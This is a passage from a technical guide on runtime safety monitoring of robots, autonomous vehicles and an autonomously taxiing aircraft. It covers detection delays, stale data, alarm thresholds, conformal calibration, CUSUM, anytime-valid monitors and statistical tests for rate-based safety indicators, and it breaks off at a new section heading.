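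### Why the average delay is not enough

A car that usually detects an error in 200 milliseconds can still hit someone the one time it takes a second. The longest delay can be far longer than the typical one. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) timed a software agent as it debugged programs and found a median of 1.53 seconds between actions and a maximum of 15.87 seconds. A monitor that updated after each action would usually have had recent information, but it would once have gone almost 16 seconds without an update.

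High percentiles are better than averages but can still hide frequent long delays. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) sensibly measures a robot's delay from the capture of the newest frame until the plan reaches the controller, on the hardware the robot will use, and reports the 95th percentile. If a robot makes ten plans a second, one plan in twenty exceeds that figure, or about one every two seconds.

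Long delays also tend to occur at bad moments. Cheng and colleagues report that the performance of one monitor for image streams falls rapidly as the number of objects in a frame grows, which would make it weakest at a busy crossing. Liu and Thapa Magar note that a processor slows down when it overheats or reaches a power limit, so every action then relies on older information.

The longest delay can occur when a task finishes early, so engineers can miss it if they only test with every task running at its slowest. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency*, give an example with three tasks on one processor. The longest reaction takes 8 time units if every task runs at its slowest, but 12 if an unrelated task finishes early. The task that produces the response then runs earlier in its cycle, before the new reading is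 ready, and doesn't pick that reading up until its next cycle.

Ordinary robot software can cause further delays. Teper and colleagues show that the default scheduler in ROS 2, a widely used set of software for building robots, can make an urgent task wait behind every less urgent one and can skip some runs altogether. For a condition that can injure someone within seconds, the specification should use a calculated upper limit on the delay. The system should also log the actual intervals between updates, because an interval above the limit means the calculation was wrong.

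### When the signal is late or missing

A late reading can look normal, so each entry needs a maximum data age, beyond which the monitor treats a reading as missing. The limit depends on how quickly the measured quantity can change. An aircraft taxiing at 25 knots with its nose five degrees off the centreline drifts sideways at about 1.1 metres a second. If the safety case allows a position error of half a metre, a reading is too old after about 0.45 seconds, and a limit of 0.4 seconds would be reasonable.

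Tests in good conditions can make a generous limit on delay look safe. In their 4,000 simulated runs, Liu and Thapa Magar counted a run as unsafe if the arm pushed an uninvolved object more than 2 centimetres or pressed on something too hard. A delay of 400 milliseconds raised the share of unsafe runs from 4.5 to 8 per cent with the camera in its usual position, and from 21.5 to 58.5 per cent with the camera turned by 60 degrees. Engineers should therefore set the limit using the hardest conditions in the operational design domain. The experiment covered one controller and one kind of disturbance, so the percentages will not carry over to other robots.

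A signal's age should be counted from when it was measured, not from when the message arrived. This matters for action chunks, because the robot carries out the later movements in a chunk well after the observation they are based on. In Liu and Thapa Magar's set-up, some actions were based on observations 450 milliseconds old, even with no processing delay. The *Physical AI* survey recommends giving each chunk an expiry time, after which the robot must check it again before using it. The clocks must also agree, since a camera clock that runs 200 milliseconds ahead makes every frame look 200 milliseconds newer than it is.

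A monitor also has to detect when data stops arriving. The packet rule in the braking study, read literally, compares the arrival times of two successive packets. If the second packet never comes, there is no interval to compare, so a monitor that runs only when a packet arrives would raise no alarm after a complete failure. The monitor therefore needs a timer that expires even when no packet arrives.

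For signals that are normally quiet, such as fault reports, a heartbeat lets the monitor detect a lost signal. The sender transmits a short message at fixed intervals, and the monitor raises an alarm if none arrives within a set time. This timeout is part of the detection delay. However, a heartbeat shows only that the sender and the connection work. A camera program can freeze on one image and keep sending heartbeats, so the monitor should also check the image's capture time.

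If no new reading arrives, the monitor can keep using the last one until the time limit passes, after which it should treat the assumption as failed. A missing reading should never reset the count of consecutive bad ones, or a faulty connection that drops every third reading could prevent the alarm indefinitely.

For the taxiing aircraft, the signal field could now state: "Estimated probability that the true offset is 2 metres or more, ten times a second; if the newest camera frame is more than 0.4 seconds old, treat the threshold as crossed." The aircraft would then brake, which it can do without the camera. Each response needs to work without the monitored signal, because a fallback that steers by that signal would fail along with the monitor. The same applies when the monitor runs on a remote server. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires safety-critical protection on the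 machine itself to keep working when the remote service fails.

Treating a missing signal as a failure causes unnecessary stops, and operators will be tempted to lengthen the time limit until the stops cease. A limit of two seconds would end most of them, but the aircraft could drift more than 2 metres sideways before the monitor reacted. If the aircraft keeps braking because its camera link drops out, the airport should repair the link instead.

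## Setting thresholds for alarms during a run

Once a team has a signal, it has to decide which readings mean the assumption has failed, and the right kind of rule depends mostly on the signal. Engineers can calculate a limit for a distance in metres, but a novelty score from a neural network has no natural scale, so the team needs recorded runs to learn what is normal. If each reading is only weak evidence, the monitor has to add up the evidence from many readings.

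### Fixed limits

In the braking study described earlier, the gap to the vehicle ahead must not fall below 2.4 metres. The alarm must trigger at a larger gap, because the measurement may be wrong and the car keeps moving while the monitor detects the problem. Suppose the range reading can be off by 0.2 metres, the car is closing at 3 metres a second and detection takes 0.1 seconds. The threshold is then 2.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.9 metres, plus any allowance for braking.

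A fixed limit needs no calibration data, and it still applies in untested conditions, provided the sensor works there. It is the best choice wherever the system can measure the danger directly and early enough to act.

The taxiing aircraft stops when the probability that it is more than 2 metres from the centreline reaches 0.3. A reviewer can check such a threshold by calculating the ratio of harms it implies. If stopping and continuing are equally good at 0.3, then 0.3 times the harm of straying equals 0.7 times the harm of a needless stop, so straying is treated as only about 2.3 times as bad. That ratio looks low, but the aircraft gets another reading a tenth of a second later, and it is usually still on the runway when it is 2 metres off the line.

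### Small error rates add up

A false alarm is an alarm that occurs while the assumption still holds. Suppose a monitor runs ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per check. If the checks are independent, it will average about 3.6 false alarms an hour, and the chance of an hour without one is below 3 per cent. To average one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the rate per check would have to be 1 in 36 million, and a team would need thousands of hours of recordings to confirm it.

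False alarms become more likely the longer a system is monitored. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that a test designed for a fixed amount of data will eventually raise a false alarm if it is repeated indefinitely, even when nothing has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect on language model evaluation scores. A common statistical test, repeated on a rolling basis, raised false alarms on 75 per cent of the drift-free streams from one dataset and 67 per cent from another.

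Requiring several bad readings in a row greatly reduces false alarms if the readings are independent. At ten readings a second and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per reading, a rule that acts on one reading produces about 360 false alarms an hour. A rule that requires three bad readings in a row produces about one every 28 hours, but it delays the alarm by two sampling periods, or 200 milliseconds.

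Real readings are rarely independent, because glare that spoils one camera frame will probably spoil the next. If each bad reading has an even chance of being followed by another, the three-reading rule produces about 45 false alarms an hour, with the same delay. Engineers should therefore use recorded data to measure how long spells of bad readings last, rather than simply multiply probabilities.

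The rule also misses a fault that produces two bad readings, then a good one, then two more bad ones. Adding up the scores over a short sliding window avoids this weakness.

### Calibrating on successful runs

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor for robots that have learned tasks from demonstrations. FIPER scores how unfamiliar the camera images are and, separately, how uncertain the controller is about its next actions. It adds up each score over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds.

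Neither score has an obvious danger level, so the team sets the thresholds by conformal calibration, which needs no examples of failure:

1. Record M successful runs and note the highest score in each.
2. Choose δ, the acceptable probability of flagging a successful run.
3. Sort the M highest scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

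The brackets mean "round up". With 50 runs and δ at 10 per cent, k is 45.9 rounded up, so the threshold is the 46th score. The formula assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are independent and take place under the same conditions. If so, the new run's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, and the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 10 per cent. Because each run contributes its highest score, the 10 per cent limit applies to the whole run, however many checks the monitor makes.

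Stricter limits need more calibration runs, at least 19 for a 5 per cent limit and at least 99 for a 1 per cent limit. With fewer, the formula gives a position past the end of the list of scores. Römer and colleagues had only ten calibration runs for each of their two physical tasks, too few for a limit below about 9 per cent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the correction for small samples, so it treats its error level as approximate.

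Römer and colleagues tested three types of threshold on five tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope. They averaged the results over target false-alarm rates from 1 to 10 per cent.

| Threshold | False-alarm limit in familiar conditions | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Average alarm time, as share of longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from the formula above | Yes | 59% | 13% | 45% |
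| Conformal band that varies during the run | Yes | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Set separately for each time step | No | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The method in the last row detects most failures and does so earliest, but it has no guarantee, because setting each step's threshold separately lets the small error rates add up again. The best choice of method depends on how serious each kind of error is. Römer and colleagues suggest that early warning may justify extra false alarms in surgery, but not in a warehouse where a misplaced object is harmless and a person has to check every alarm. For robots that stop and start again after each alarm, *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reports a break-even false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent in simulation.

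Thresholds that change during a run also require runs to proceed at a similar pace. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because unfamiliar conditions can change how fast a robot works. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids time-dependent thresholds because its runs vary widely in length.

### When conditions no longer match the calibration runs

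Both guaranteed thresholds in the table flagged more successful runs than even the loosest target allowed. Römer and colleagues attribute this to the many test runs that used altered objects or starting positions, since the guarantee covers only familiar conditions. They also suspect that more calibration runs, kept separate from the runs used to train the monitor, would have helped.

This is awkward for a monitor meant to detect unfamiliar conditions. The guarantee usefully limits how often the alarm sounds while conditions are normal, but it no longer applies once they change. Successful runs may then trigger the alarm at a rate far above δ, and failing runs may not trigger it at all. Even in familiar conditions, the guarantee does not cover missed failures, so a threshold that no run ever reaches would satisfy it.

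Calibrating a failure detector on a wider range of conditions can improve it. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the runs used to train and calibrate a detector. On a physical robot with one controller, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. This was still below the 0.73 that predicting failure every time would have scored. With a second controller, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure.

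A specification that uses a calibrated threshold should therefore record the number of calibration runs and the conditions they covered. Where possible, a separate entry should specify a check on those conditions using a physical quantity, such as brightness. The team should not quote δ as the false-alarm rate to expect in service.

### Adding up weak evidence

A knock can leave a sensor slightly misaligned, so that its readings are a little too high from then on but never extreme. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954 and is common in factory quality control, detects such shifts by adding up small excesses:

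Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − μ − k)

Here xₙ is the latest reading, μ is the normal average, and k is an allowance that the rule subtracts at each reading. The sum S starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift that engineers want to detect. The sum never falls below zero, so a long spell of good readings cannot cancel out a later fault.

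Suppose a car's two position estimates normally differ by 0.2 metres, and engineers set the allowance k to 0.1 metres and the alarm threshold h to 0.4 metres. Each reading adds its difference, minus 0.3 metres, to a running sum. Differences of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres give sums of 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 metres, so the alarm sounds at the fourth reading. A rule that required three consecutive differences above 0.3 metres would not yet have raised an alarm.

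Engineers cannot copy alarm settings from a factory without checking how often their own system takes readings. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with k at 0.5 standard deviations and h at 5, which averages 465 readings between false alarms. That is almost three weeks for a machine part measured once an hour, but 47 seconds for a sensor read ten times a second.

Raising h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the classical lower limit on the average delay, counted in readings:

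delay ≥ ln(γ) / D

γ is the average number of readings between false alarms, and D is the average amount of evidence that each reading provides once the change has happened. The limit is approximate and becomes accurate when false alarms are rare. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches the best possible delay in that case.

The table below applies the formula to ten independent, normally distributed readings a second. For such readings, D is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations.

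| Shift, in standard deviations | Delay at one false alarm an hour | Delay at one false alarm per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.4 s | 13.9 s |
| 1 | 2.1 s | 3.5 s |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 0.9 s |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds only about two-thirds to the detection delay, whereas halving the size of the shift quadruples it. CUSUM therefore suits modest, lasting shifts that leave the system several seconds to respond, and is a poor choice for detecting a pedestrian stepping into the road. False alarms will be more frequent than these figures imply if the readings depend on one another.

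If engineers do not know how a score is distributed, they can set the alarm threshold h by conformal calibration. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) uses this method for a robot failure detector because thresholds tied to each time step worked badly on long tasks.

### Limits that hold however long the monitor runs

CUSUM can make false alarms rare, but it will eventually raise one. An anytime-valid monitor limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) writes this requirement as P(τ < ∞) ≤ α when the assumption holds throughout, where τ is the time of the first alarm and α is the chosen limit.

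The method is like betting against the assumption, starting with £1. If the assumption is true, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues (Ville's inequality). A balance of £20 is therefore good evidence that the assumption is false.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to barrier certificates, a type of safety proof. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a non-negative number to every state of a system, with a value of at least 1 outside the safe region. If the expected value of B never rises from one step to the next, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most the value of B at the start. A robot that starts in a state where B is 0.05 would then have at least a 95 per cent chance of staying in the safe region.

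When a neural network has learned B from examples, its expected value may in fact rise in some states, and the proof then fails. The monitor tests whether

E[B(xₜ₊₁) | everything observed up to t] ≤ B(xₜ)

where xₜ is the state at step t. The evidence against this condition starts at 1, and after each step the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(B(xₜ₊₁) − B(xₜ))

The bet size λ must depend only on earlier observations and must not exceed 1/B(xₜ), so that the evidence cannot become negative. With λ at 5, a rise in B from 0.10 to 0.12 multiplies the evidence by 1.1. Cao and colleagues use a larger λ when B has been rising steadily and set it to zero when B has been falling. The standard rule raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5 per cent limit.

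The first simulations covered two systems with valid certificates, using 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. Under the standard rule with a 5 per cent limit, no starting state produced false alarms in more than 0.9 per cent of its runs. On two systems with invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5 per cent for 82 and 79 per cent of starting states. With a simpler monitor that used the value of B directly, it exceeded 5 per cent for only 18 and 24 per cent of starting states.

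The team then tested a simulated robot arm with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. Stopping the arm when the monitor raised an alarm reduced this to 19, and none of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm. For this test, the team lowered the threshold early in each run to get alarms sooner, which by their formula raises the false-alarm limit from 10 to about 27 per cent. With the standard threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs.

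The monitor most often missed exits that happened within 35 to 39 steps, or just under two seconds, before enough evidence had built up. It is not guaranteed to detect an invalid certificate in time, or at all. An alarm also does not mean that danger is close, a limitation Rushby warned of in assumption monitors generally. In one of the simulated systems, the monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of runs after a disturbance made the certificate invalid, yet none left the safe region.

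The false-alarm limit depends on the monitor having accurate data on the system's state. The robot's certificate used 134 quantities from the simulator, including the positions of objects. A physical robot would have to estimate many of these, and estimation errors could cause or hide alarms. The limit also applies to each run separately, because the evidence returns to 1 at the start of each. At 5 per cent, 1,000 runs could produce about 50 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 1,000 runs within 5 per cent, a team could divide the limit equally among them, but the evidence would then have to reach 20,000 before an alarm. Restarting the evidence within a run causes a similar problem, because *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) warns that the guarantee does not automatically hold after repeated restarts.

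*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) shows that a guarantee can fail badly when its conditions do not hold. Han and Qu used an anytime-valid monitor to adjust forecasts of quantities such as weather and traffic. With a 5 per cent limit on false alarms, they expected alarms in at most about 7 of 135 runs on uncontaminated data, but all 135 raised one. The guarantee required the readings to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. On artificial readings that met this requirement, the same method raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. When they ran the whole forecasting system on artificial data without drift, all 60 runs raised alarms because the system's own adjustments affected the readings.

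The barrier monitor does not need exchangeable readings, because it tests the expected next value given everything that came before. It is still worth running the finished monitor on clean data for as long as it will operate in service and counting the alarms, as Han and Qu recommend.

Anytime-valid monitors suit long runs in which false alarms are a serious problem and the system can wait for evidence. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives an example with a 1 per cent limit and weak evidence in which detection takes about 92 readings, or 9 seconds at ten readings a second.

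### Slow decline

Some monitors compare the latest readings with a rolling reference, such as the average over the past week. A rolling reference adjusts to harmless changes, but it also adjusts to gradual faults, so the monitor can miss them. If a camera turns by 0.01 degrees a week, each week's readings look almost the same as the last, and after a year the camera is off by half a degree. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* notes that once the reference and the current window both contain only data from after a change, there is no difference left to detect.

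The remedy is to use a reference fixed at release. A CUSUM with a fixed μ will eventually detect a small lasting shift, though only after a long delay. A fixed reference can also become outdated. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) observes that hardware wear and sensor drift can make calibrated thresholds inaccurate, so long deployments may need new ones. But recalibrating on recent runs makes the decline part of the new reference. A team that recalibrates should keep the original reference alongside the new one, limit how far the two may differ, and have someone approve each change.

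### Warning levels and hysteresis

One threshold often has to both give early notice and prevent harm, but two thresholds can do this better. *SentryVLA* (2026) describes a robot arm that moved towards the edge of its reach until its built-in safety system forced a protective stop. With an added monitor, an anomaly score crossed its threshold earlier, and the arm paused to wait for help without triggering that stop. Some errors in the learned threshold were tolerable because the built-in limit remained as a backup.

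The warning level needs its own response, such as slowing down, or people will learn to ignore it. If that response causes little disruption, the team can accept more false alarms at the warning level than at the stop level.

A signal that hovers around a threshold can switch a response on and off several times a second. Hysteresis prevents this by ending the response at a lower level than the one that starts it, often after the signal has stayed below that level for a minimum time. Hysteresis does not help when new alarms keep arriving. In Han and Qu's worst case, new alarms arrived every 5 to 10 steps, but the response to each took 50 steps to fade, so the response stayed on. The forecast error peaked at 12 times that of the same system without the response. A specification should limit how far repeated alarms can extend or strengthen a response.

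For the taxiing aircraft, the threshold field could now read: "At a probability of 0.15 or higher, a warning starts and the aircraft slows to 10 knots. The warning ends once the probability has been below 0.1 for five seconds. At 0.3 or higher, the aircraft stops, and the stop does not end automatically." The warning figures are invented and would need testing on recorded taxi runs. The stop does not end automatically because only the ground supervisor may release the aircraft.

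## Setting thresholds on rates counted over many runs

Some assumptions are about how often something happens, so no single run can show that they have failed. The threshold for such an assumption is a number of events over a stated exposure. It should be high enough that the count rarely exceeds it by chance, but low enough that the count soon exceeds it if the rate really gets worse.

### From a safety target to a count

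Aviation authorities usually start from a target level of safety, which is the highest acceptable probability of a harmful event per unit of operation. Denney and Pai's limit of one lateral runway excursion (an aircraft running off the side of the runway) per million taxi operations is a sample target of this kind, written as a count instead of a probability. A team that records flight hours can convert operations to hours by multiplying the number of operations by their average length.

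They also derive an indicator for taxiing on a wet runway at dusk. If a tenth of all taxi operations take place in those conditions, a million operations include 100,000 of them, so the indicator becomes at most 1 excursion in 100,000. This assigns the whole allowance for a million operations to a tenth of the traffic. After one excursion on a wet runway at dusk, another in any other conditions would breach the overall target, so a careful team would divide the allowance between these conditions and the rest.

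Counts this small are weak evidence of the true rate. If the true rate were exactly one excursion per million operations, 26 per cent of million-operation periods would still have two or more. At double that rate, 41 per cent of periods would have at most one excursion and so would pass.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe a stricter calculation from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. If A is the highest acceptable rate and α is the accepted risk of passing a system that exceeds it, the system must complete an exposure τ without a single event:

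τ = −ln(α) / A

For a rate of one in a million and a 5 per cent risk, τ is 3 million operations. An airport with 500 taxi operations a day would take more than 16 years to complete that many.

If an excursion happens during the test, Betschinske and colleagues count that test as failed and require a new one, rather than letting the team continue until the figures look good again. A test that allows one excursion needs 4.74 million operations. If a team switches to this longer test only after seeing an excursion, its risk of passing a system at the limit rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

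### Updating the estimate for one safeguard

Waiting for excursions would take too long, so Denney and Pai also count failures of barriers, the safeguards that should prevent excursions. One barrier disengages the camera network when the aircraft has strayed too far or for too long. Its integrity is the probability that it works when the aircraft needs it. The example has five steps:

1. In 32 flight tests, the barrier worked 24 times and failed 8 times. Its estimated integrity is 24/32 = 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.075.
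2. Adding one standard deviation gives 0.83, or roughly 8 successes in 10. The indicator is therefore at most 2 failed disengagements in 10 taxi operations.
3. In service, the operator wants to move more aircraft through the runway, so it lets the network stay in control through larger deviations than the safety case specifies. Over 10 operations, the barrier fails 4 times by its original definition.
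4. Adding these results to the tests gives a new estimate of (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42, or 0.71.
5. A risk model combines the barriers with the events that call on them. The estimated probability of an excursion rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000.

Step 4 is Bayesian updating, which revises an earlier estimate using new data. With the beta distribution that Denney and Pai use, this means adding the new counts of successes and failures to the old counts.

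The risk ratio is the current estimated probability of the harmful event divided by the approved baseline. Here it is 2.386/1.5998, or 1.49, so the estimated risk has risen by about half. The risk category stays at "low", so anyone who looked only at the category would miss the increase.

Denney and Pai present these numbers as illustrations, and anyone reusing them would need to correct them first. Most of the increase comes from the estimated frequency of obscured runway markings, the event the barrier must respond to, which rose by a third, from 5 to 6.7 per cent. The barrier's chance of failing rose by only a seventh, from 25 to 28.6 per cent. Multiplying the two increases gives 1.52, close to the published ratio.

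The two estimates also differ on how often the aircraft needed the barrier. The integrity estimate counts all ten operations as demands on the barrier, which worked in six of them. The estimate for the markings counts only the four operations in which the barrier failed. If there were four demands, the barrier failed every time, and the same multiplication gives an increase of 1.8 times. If there were ten, the markings were obscured far more often than assumed in the model, and the increase is 2.2 times. A specification should therefore state whether it measures exposure in operations or demands.

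Another weakness of step 4 is that the 32 tests were done before the operator changed the barrier. If the change cut the barrier's integrity to 0.60, the combined estimate would still be about 0.65 after 64 more operations. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues avoid this problem with a rule that lowers confidence in a claim as soon as a violation occurs and restores it gradually. The rule also reacts to chance failures, so they suggest acting only when the drop in confidence persists. A simpler remedy is to start a new count at each change and compare it with the old one.

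### Whether the baseline meets the target

Denney and Pai assume that the baseline risk meets the target level of safety, but their figures do not support this. The baseline probability of 1.6 in 100,000 is 16 times the sample target of 1 in a million, and it also exceeds the looser limit of 1 in 100,000 for the wet runway at dusk. On these figures, the aircraft was over its limit before the operator changed anything, so the example cannot show that the change was acceptable.

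The baseline is also in the wrong risk category. Denney and Pai label it "extremely remote", using categories from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In the FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2022), "extremely remote" covers probabilities from 1 in a billion up to 1 in 10 million. The baseline belongs two categories higher, under "probable", which would make the risk medium instead of low.

Categories such as the manual's are also poor at revealing gradual change. "Probable" covers probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a factor of 100. A probability that rises by 49 per cent leaves the category only if it started above about 67 in 100,000.

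The risk ratio is more robust because an error that affects the baseline and the current estimate by the same factor cancels out. Denney and Pai offer it partly for that reason, because they accept that people may distrust absolute probabilities for such rare events. However, their general definition also allows division by the safety target, so whoever writes the specification has to state which denominator applies. Measured against the target of 1 in 100,000, the ratio would have been 1.6 at release and 2.4 after the change.

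### Practical drift

In the next part of the example, the operator also accepts wider deviations from the centreline, so emergency braking starts later. The estimated probability of an excursion rises to 2.4 in 10,000, 15 times the baseline. The airport would still have a 79 per cent chance of completing 1,000 taxi operations without an excursion, and its staff could reasonably believe that both changes had worked.

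This is how practical drift goes unnoticed. Denney and Pai regard such relaxations as ordinary trade-offs between safety and performance, made without intending to undermine safety. They distinguish practical drift from changes in the operating environment, such as more frequent fog, which can raise the risk even if the operator changes nothing.

One proposed way to detect practical drift is to calculate the risk ratio at regular intervals of exposure and fit a straight line through the results. A rising line means that risk is growing, and its slope shows how fast. Each ratio should always compare current risk with the baseline approved at release, because six successive increases of 49 per cent multiply the risk by about 11, although each would look modest compared with the previous interval.

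The trend line needs a margin of error, which the example lacks. Denney and Pai's prototype software passes only average estimates through the risk model, without their uncertainty. With so few observations, the ratio could rise or fall several times by chance.

### Testing "at most 2 in 10"

Suppose the barrier has not changed at all and still works 75 per cent of the time. The number of failures in ten independent demands then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of three or more is

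1 − (0.056 + 0.188 + 0.282) = 0.47

where the numbers in brackets are the chances of no failures, one and two. The indicator would therefore be breached by chance in 47 per cent of batches, and the chance of at least one breach in three batches is 85 per cent. Even the 4 failures in the example are weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged barrier would fail four or more times in 22 per cent of batches.

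The threshold chosen in step 2 causes this. A limit of 2 failures in 10 is stricter than the barrier's failure rate in testing, which was 1 in 4. A team may have good reason to want that improvement, but then a breach does not mean that the barrier has got worse.

Raising the limit without lengthening the batch would not help much. A limit of 5 failures in 10 would cut false alarms to 2 per cent, but would detect a fall in integrity from 75 to 60 per cent in only 17 per cent of batches. The table compares the published indicator with one that uses about six times the exposure.

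| True integrity | Chance of breaching "at most 2 in 10" | Chance of breaching "at most 21 in 62" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | Below 0.1% |
| 75% | 47% | 4% |
| 60% | 83% | 80% |

Both indicators usually detect the fall to 60 per cent, but only the longer one also keeps false alarms rare. It requires 62 demands, or about 1,240 taxi operations if obscured markings place a demand on the barrier in 5 per cent of them.

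The calculation also assumes that the barrier's integrity is known to be 75 per cent. After only 32 tests, the true figure could plausibly be between about 60 and 90 per cent. More testing before release would improve both the indicator and the safety case.

### Testing a trigger 10 per cent above the tested rate

The York table's trigger for missed pedestrians is a rate more than 10 per cent above the one in testing. This requires a different calculation from the one for a barrier, because misses are counted over distance, whereas a barrier works or fails on each demand. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) associates probabilities per demand with Bernoulli models, which lead to the binomial distribution, and rates with Poisson models. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when events occur independently and at a constant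 average rate.

In the earlier example, the detector had 5 misses per 1,000 miles in testing and the trigger was 5.5. If the team checks every 1,000 miles, 6 misses will set off the trigger. A detector whose miss rate had not changed since testing would have 6 or more misses in 38 per cent of those checks.

A more useful trigger would raise false alarms in only 5 per cent of checks and detect a real increase 80 per cent of the time. Let m be the number of misses expected at the tested rate. When counts are large, a Poisson count varies around its average with a standard deviation equal to the square root of that average. The alarm limit must then be about m + 1.645√m to keep false alarms to 5 per cent. To detect a 10 per cent increase 80 per cent of the time, the higher average, 1.1m, must exceed that limit by 0.84 of its own standard deviations:

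1.1m − 0.84√(1.1m) = m + 1.645√m

The solution is m ≈ 640. The table gives the corresponding exposure for larger increases, with exact Poisson probabilities where the counts are small.

| Increase in the miss rate | Misses expected at the tested rate | Distance at 5 misses per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 640 | 128,000 miles |
| 25% | About 110 | 22,000 miles |
| 50% | About 30 | 6,000 miles |
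| 100% | About 10 | 2,000 miles |

A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 200 miles a day would cover 128,000 miles in just over six days, whereas one car would take 640 days.

The alarm limit for detecting a 10 per cent increase is about 682 misses, which is 6.5 per cent above the tested rate. An alarm set at 10 per cent above the tested rate would miss a true 10 per cent increase about half the time. Because "10 per cent above" could mean either the increase that matters or the count that sets off the alarm, the specification should state the two separately.

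More exposure is needed if the tested rate comes from a test of the same length as the period in service. The two rates are then equally uncertain, and the test and the period in service each need about 1,300 expected misses. Misses also tend to cluster, since a detector that overlooks one person in a group may overlook the next. If they always came in pairs, the required number of misses would double. Counting each encounter once, however many people or camera frames it involves, reduces this problem.

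Every threshold on a count therefore needs an exposure, a false-alarm rate and the smallest change it can reliably detect. For a small fleet, the York entry might become "more than 15 missed pedestrians in 2,000 miles", with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 84 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. The team can then see that this threshold is unlikely to detect a 10 per cent increase. If an increase of that size matters to the safety case, the team needs to count over more miles.

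The false-alarm rate should cover the whole period of service. A check with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, repeated monthly on fresh data, has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

### Counting events that come before harm

When harm is rare, a team can count something that happens more often and sometimes leads to it. Safety engineers call such a count a leading indicator. Ratiu and colleagues give unexpected activations of a fail-safe as an example. They note that UL 4600 does not allow teams to rely only on lagging indicators, which count harm or incidents that have already happened.

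The FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2026) similarly tells staff not to use the worst credible effect as a safety performance target. It suggests counting less severe events, such as unauthorised vehicle movements on taxiways, over a set number of airport operations. It also warns that an event with no recorded occurrences can still happen.

To set a threshold for a precursor, the team needs to know how often it leads to harm:

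acceptable precursor rate = acceptable rate of harm / probability that a precursor leads to harm

Betschinske and colleagues discuss automatic emergency braking, which can brake without cause when the system wrongly predicts a collision. Not every false prediction makes the car brake, so false predictions are more frequent than false braking. Suppose the limit is one false braking event per 100,000 kilometres, and one false prediction in 50 leads to braking. The limit for false predictions is then one per 2,000 kilometres. If the accepted risk of passing a system that exceeds the limit is 5 per cent, the car must drive 300,000 kilometres without false braking, or 6,000 kilometres without a false prediction.

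The saving depends on the figure of one in 50, which also has to come from data. Betschinske and colleagues suggest replaying recordings from older vehicles through the new software, but the team must show that the old recordings produce a similar mix of false predictions. If each of the two estimates has a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that the combined result is wrong can be as high as 5 per cent.

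The link between precursor and harm can also change while the system is in use. If a software update makes the car brake after one false prediction in 20 instead of one in 50, false braking becomes 2.5 times as frequent even though the number of false predictions stays the same. A specification that relies on a precursor should therefore treat the link as another assumption and require a new estimate of it after any update that could affect it.

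Lagging indicators can be used to check leading ones. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 strongly recommends comparing what leading metrics predict with what later happens, and recalibrating the metrics. Ratiu and colleagues also propose monitoring for incidents that occur without warning from any lower-level indicator. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues recommend keeping leading and lagging evidence under separate claims, so that a failed disengagement does not count twice when it ends in an excursion.

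### Keeping the metric when operations change

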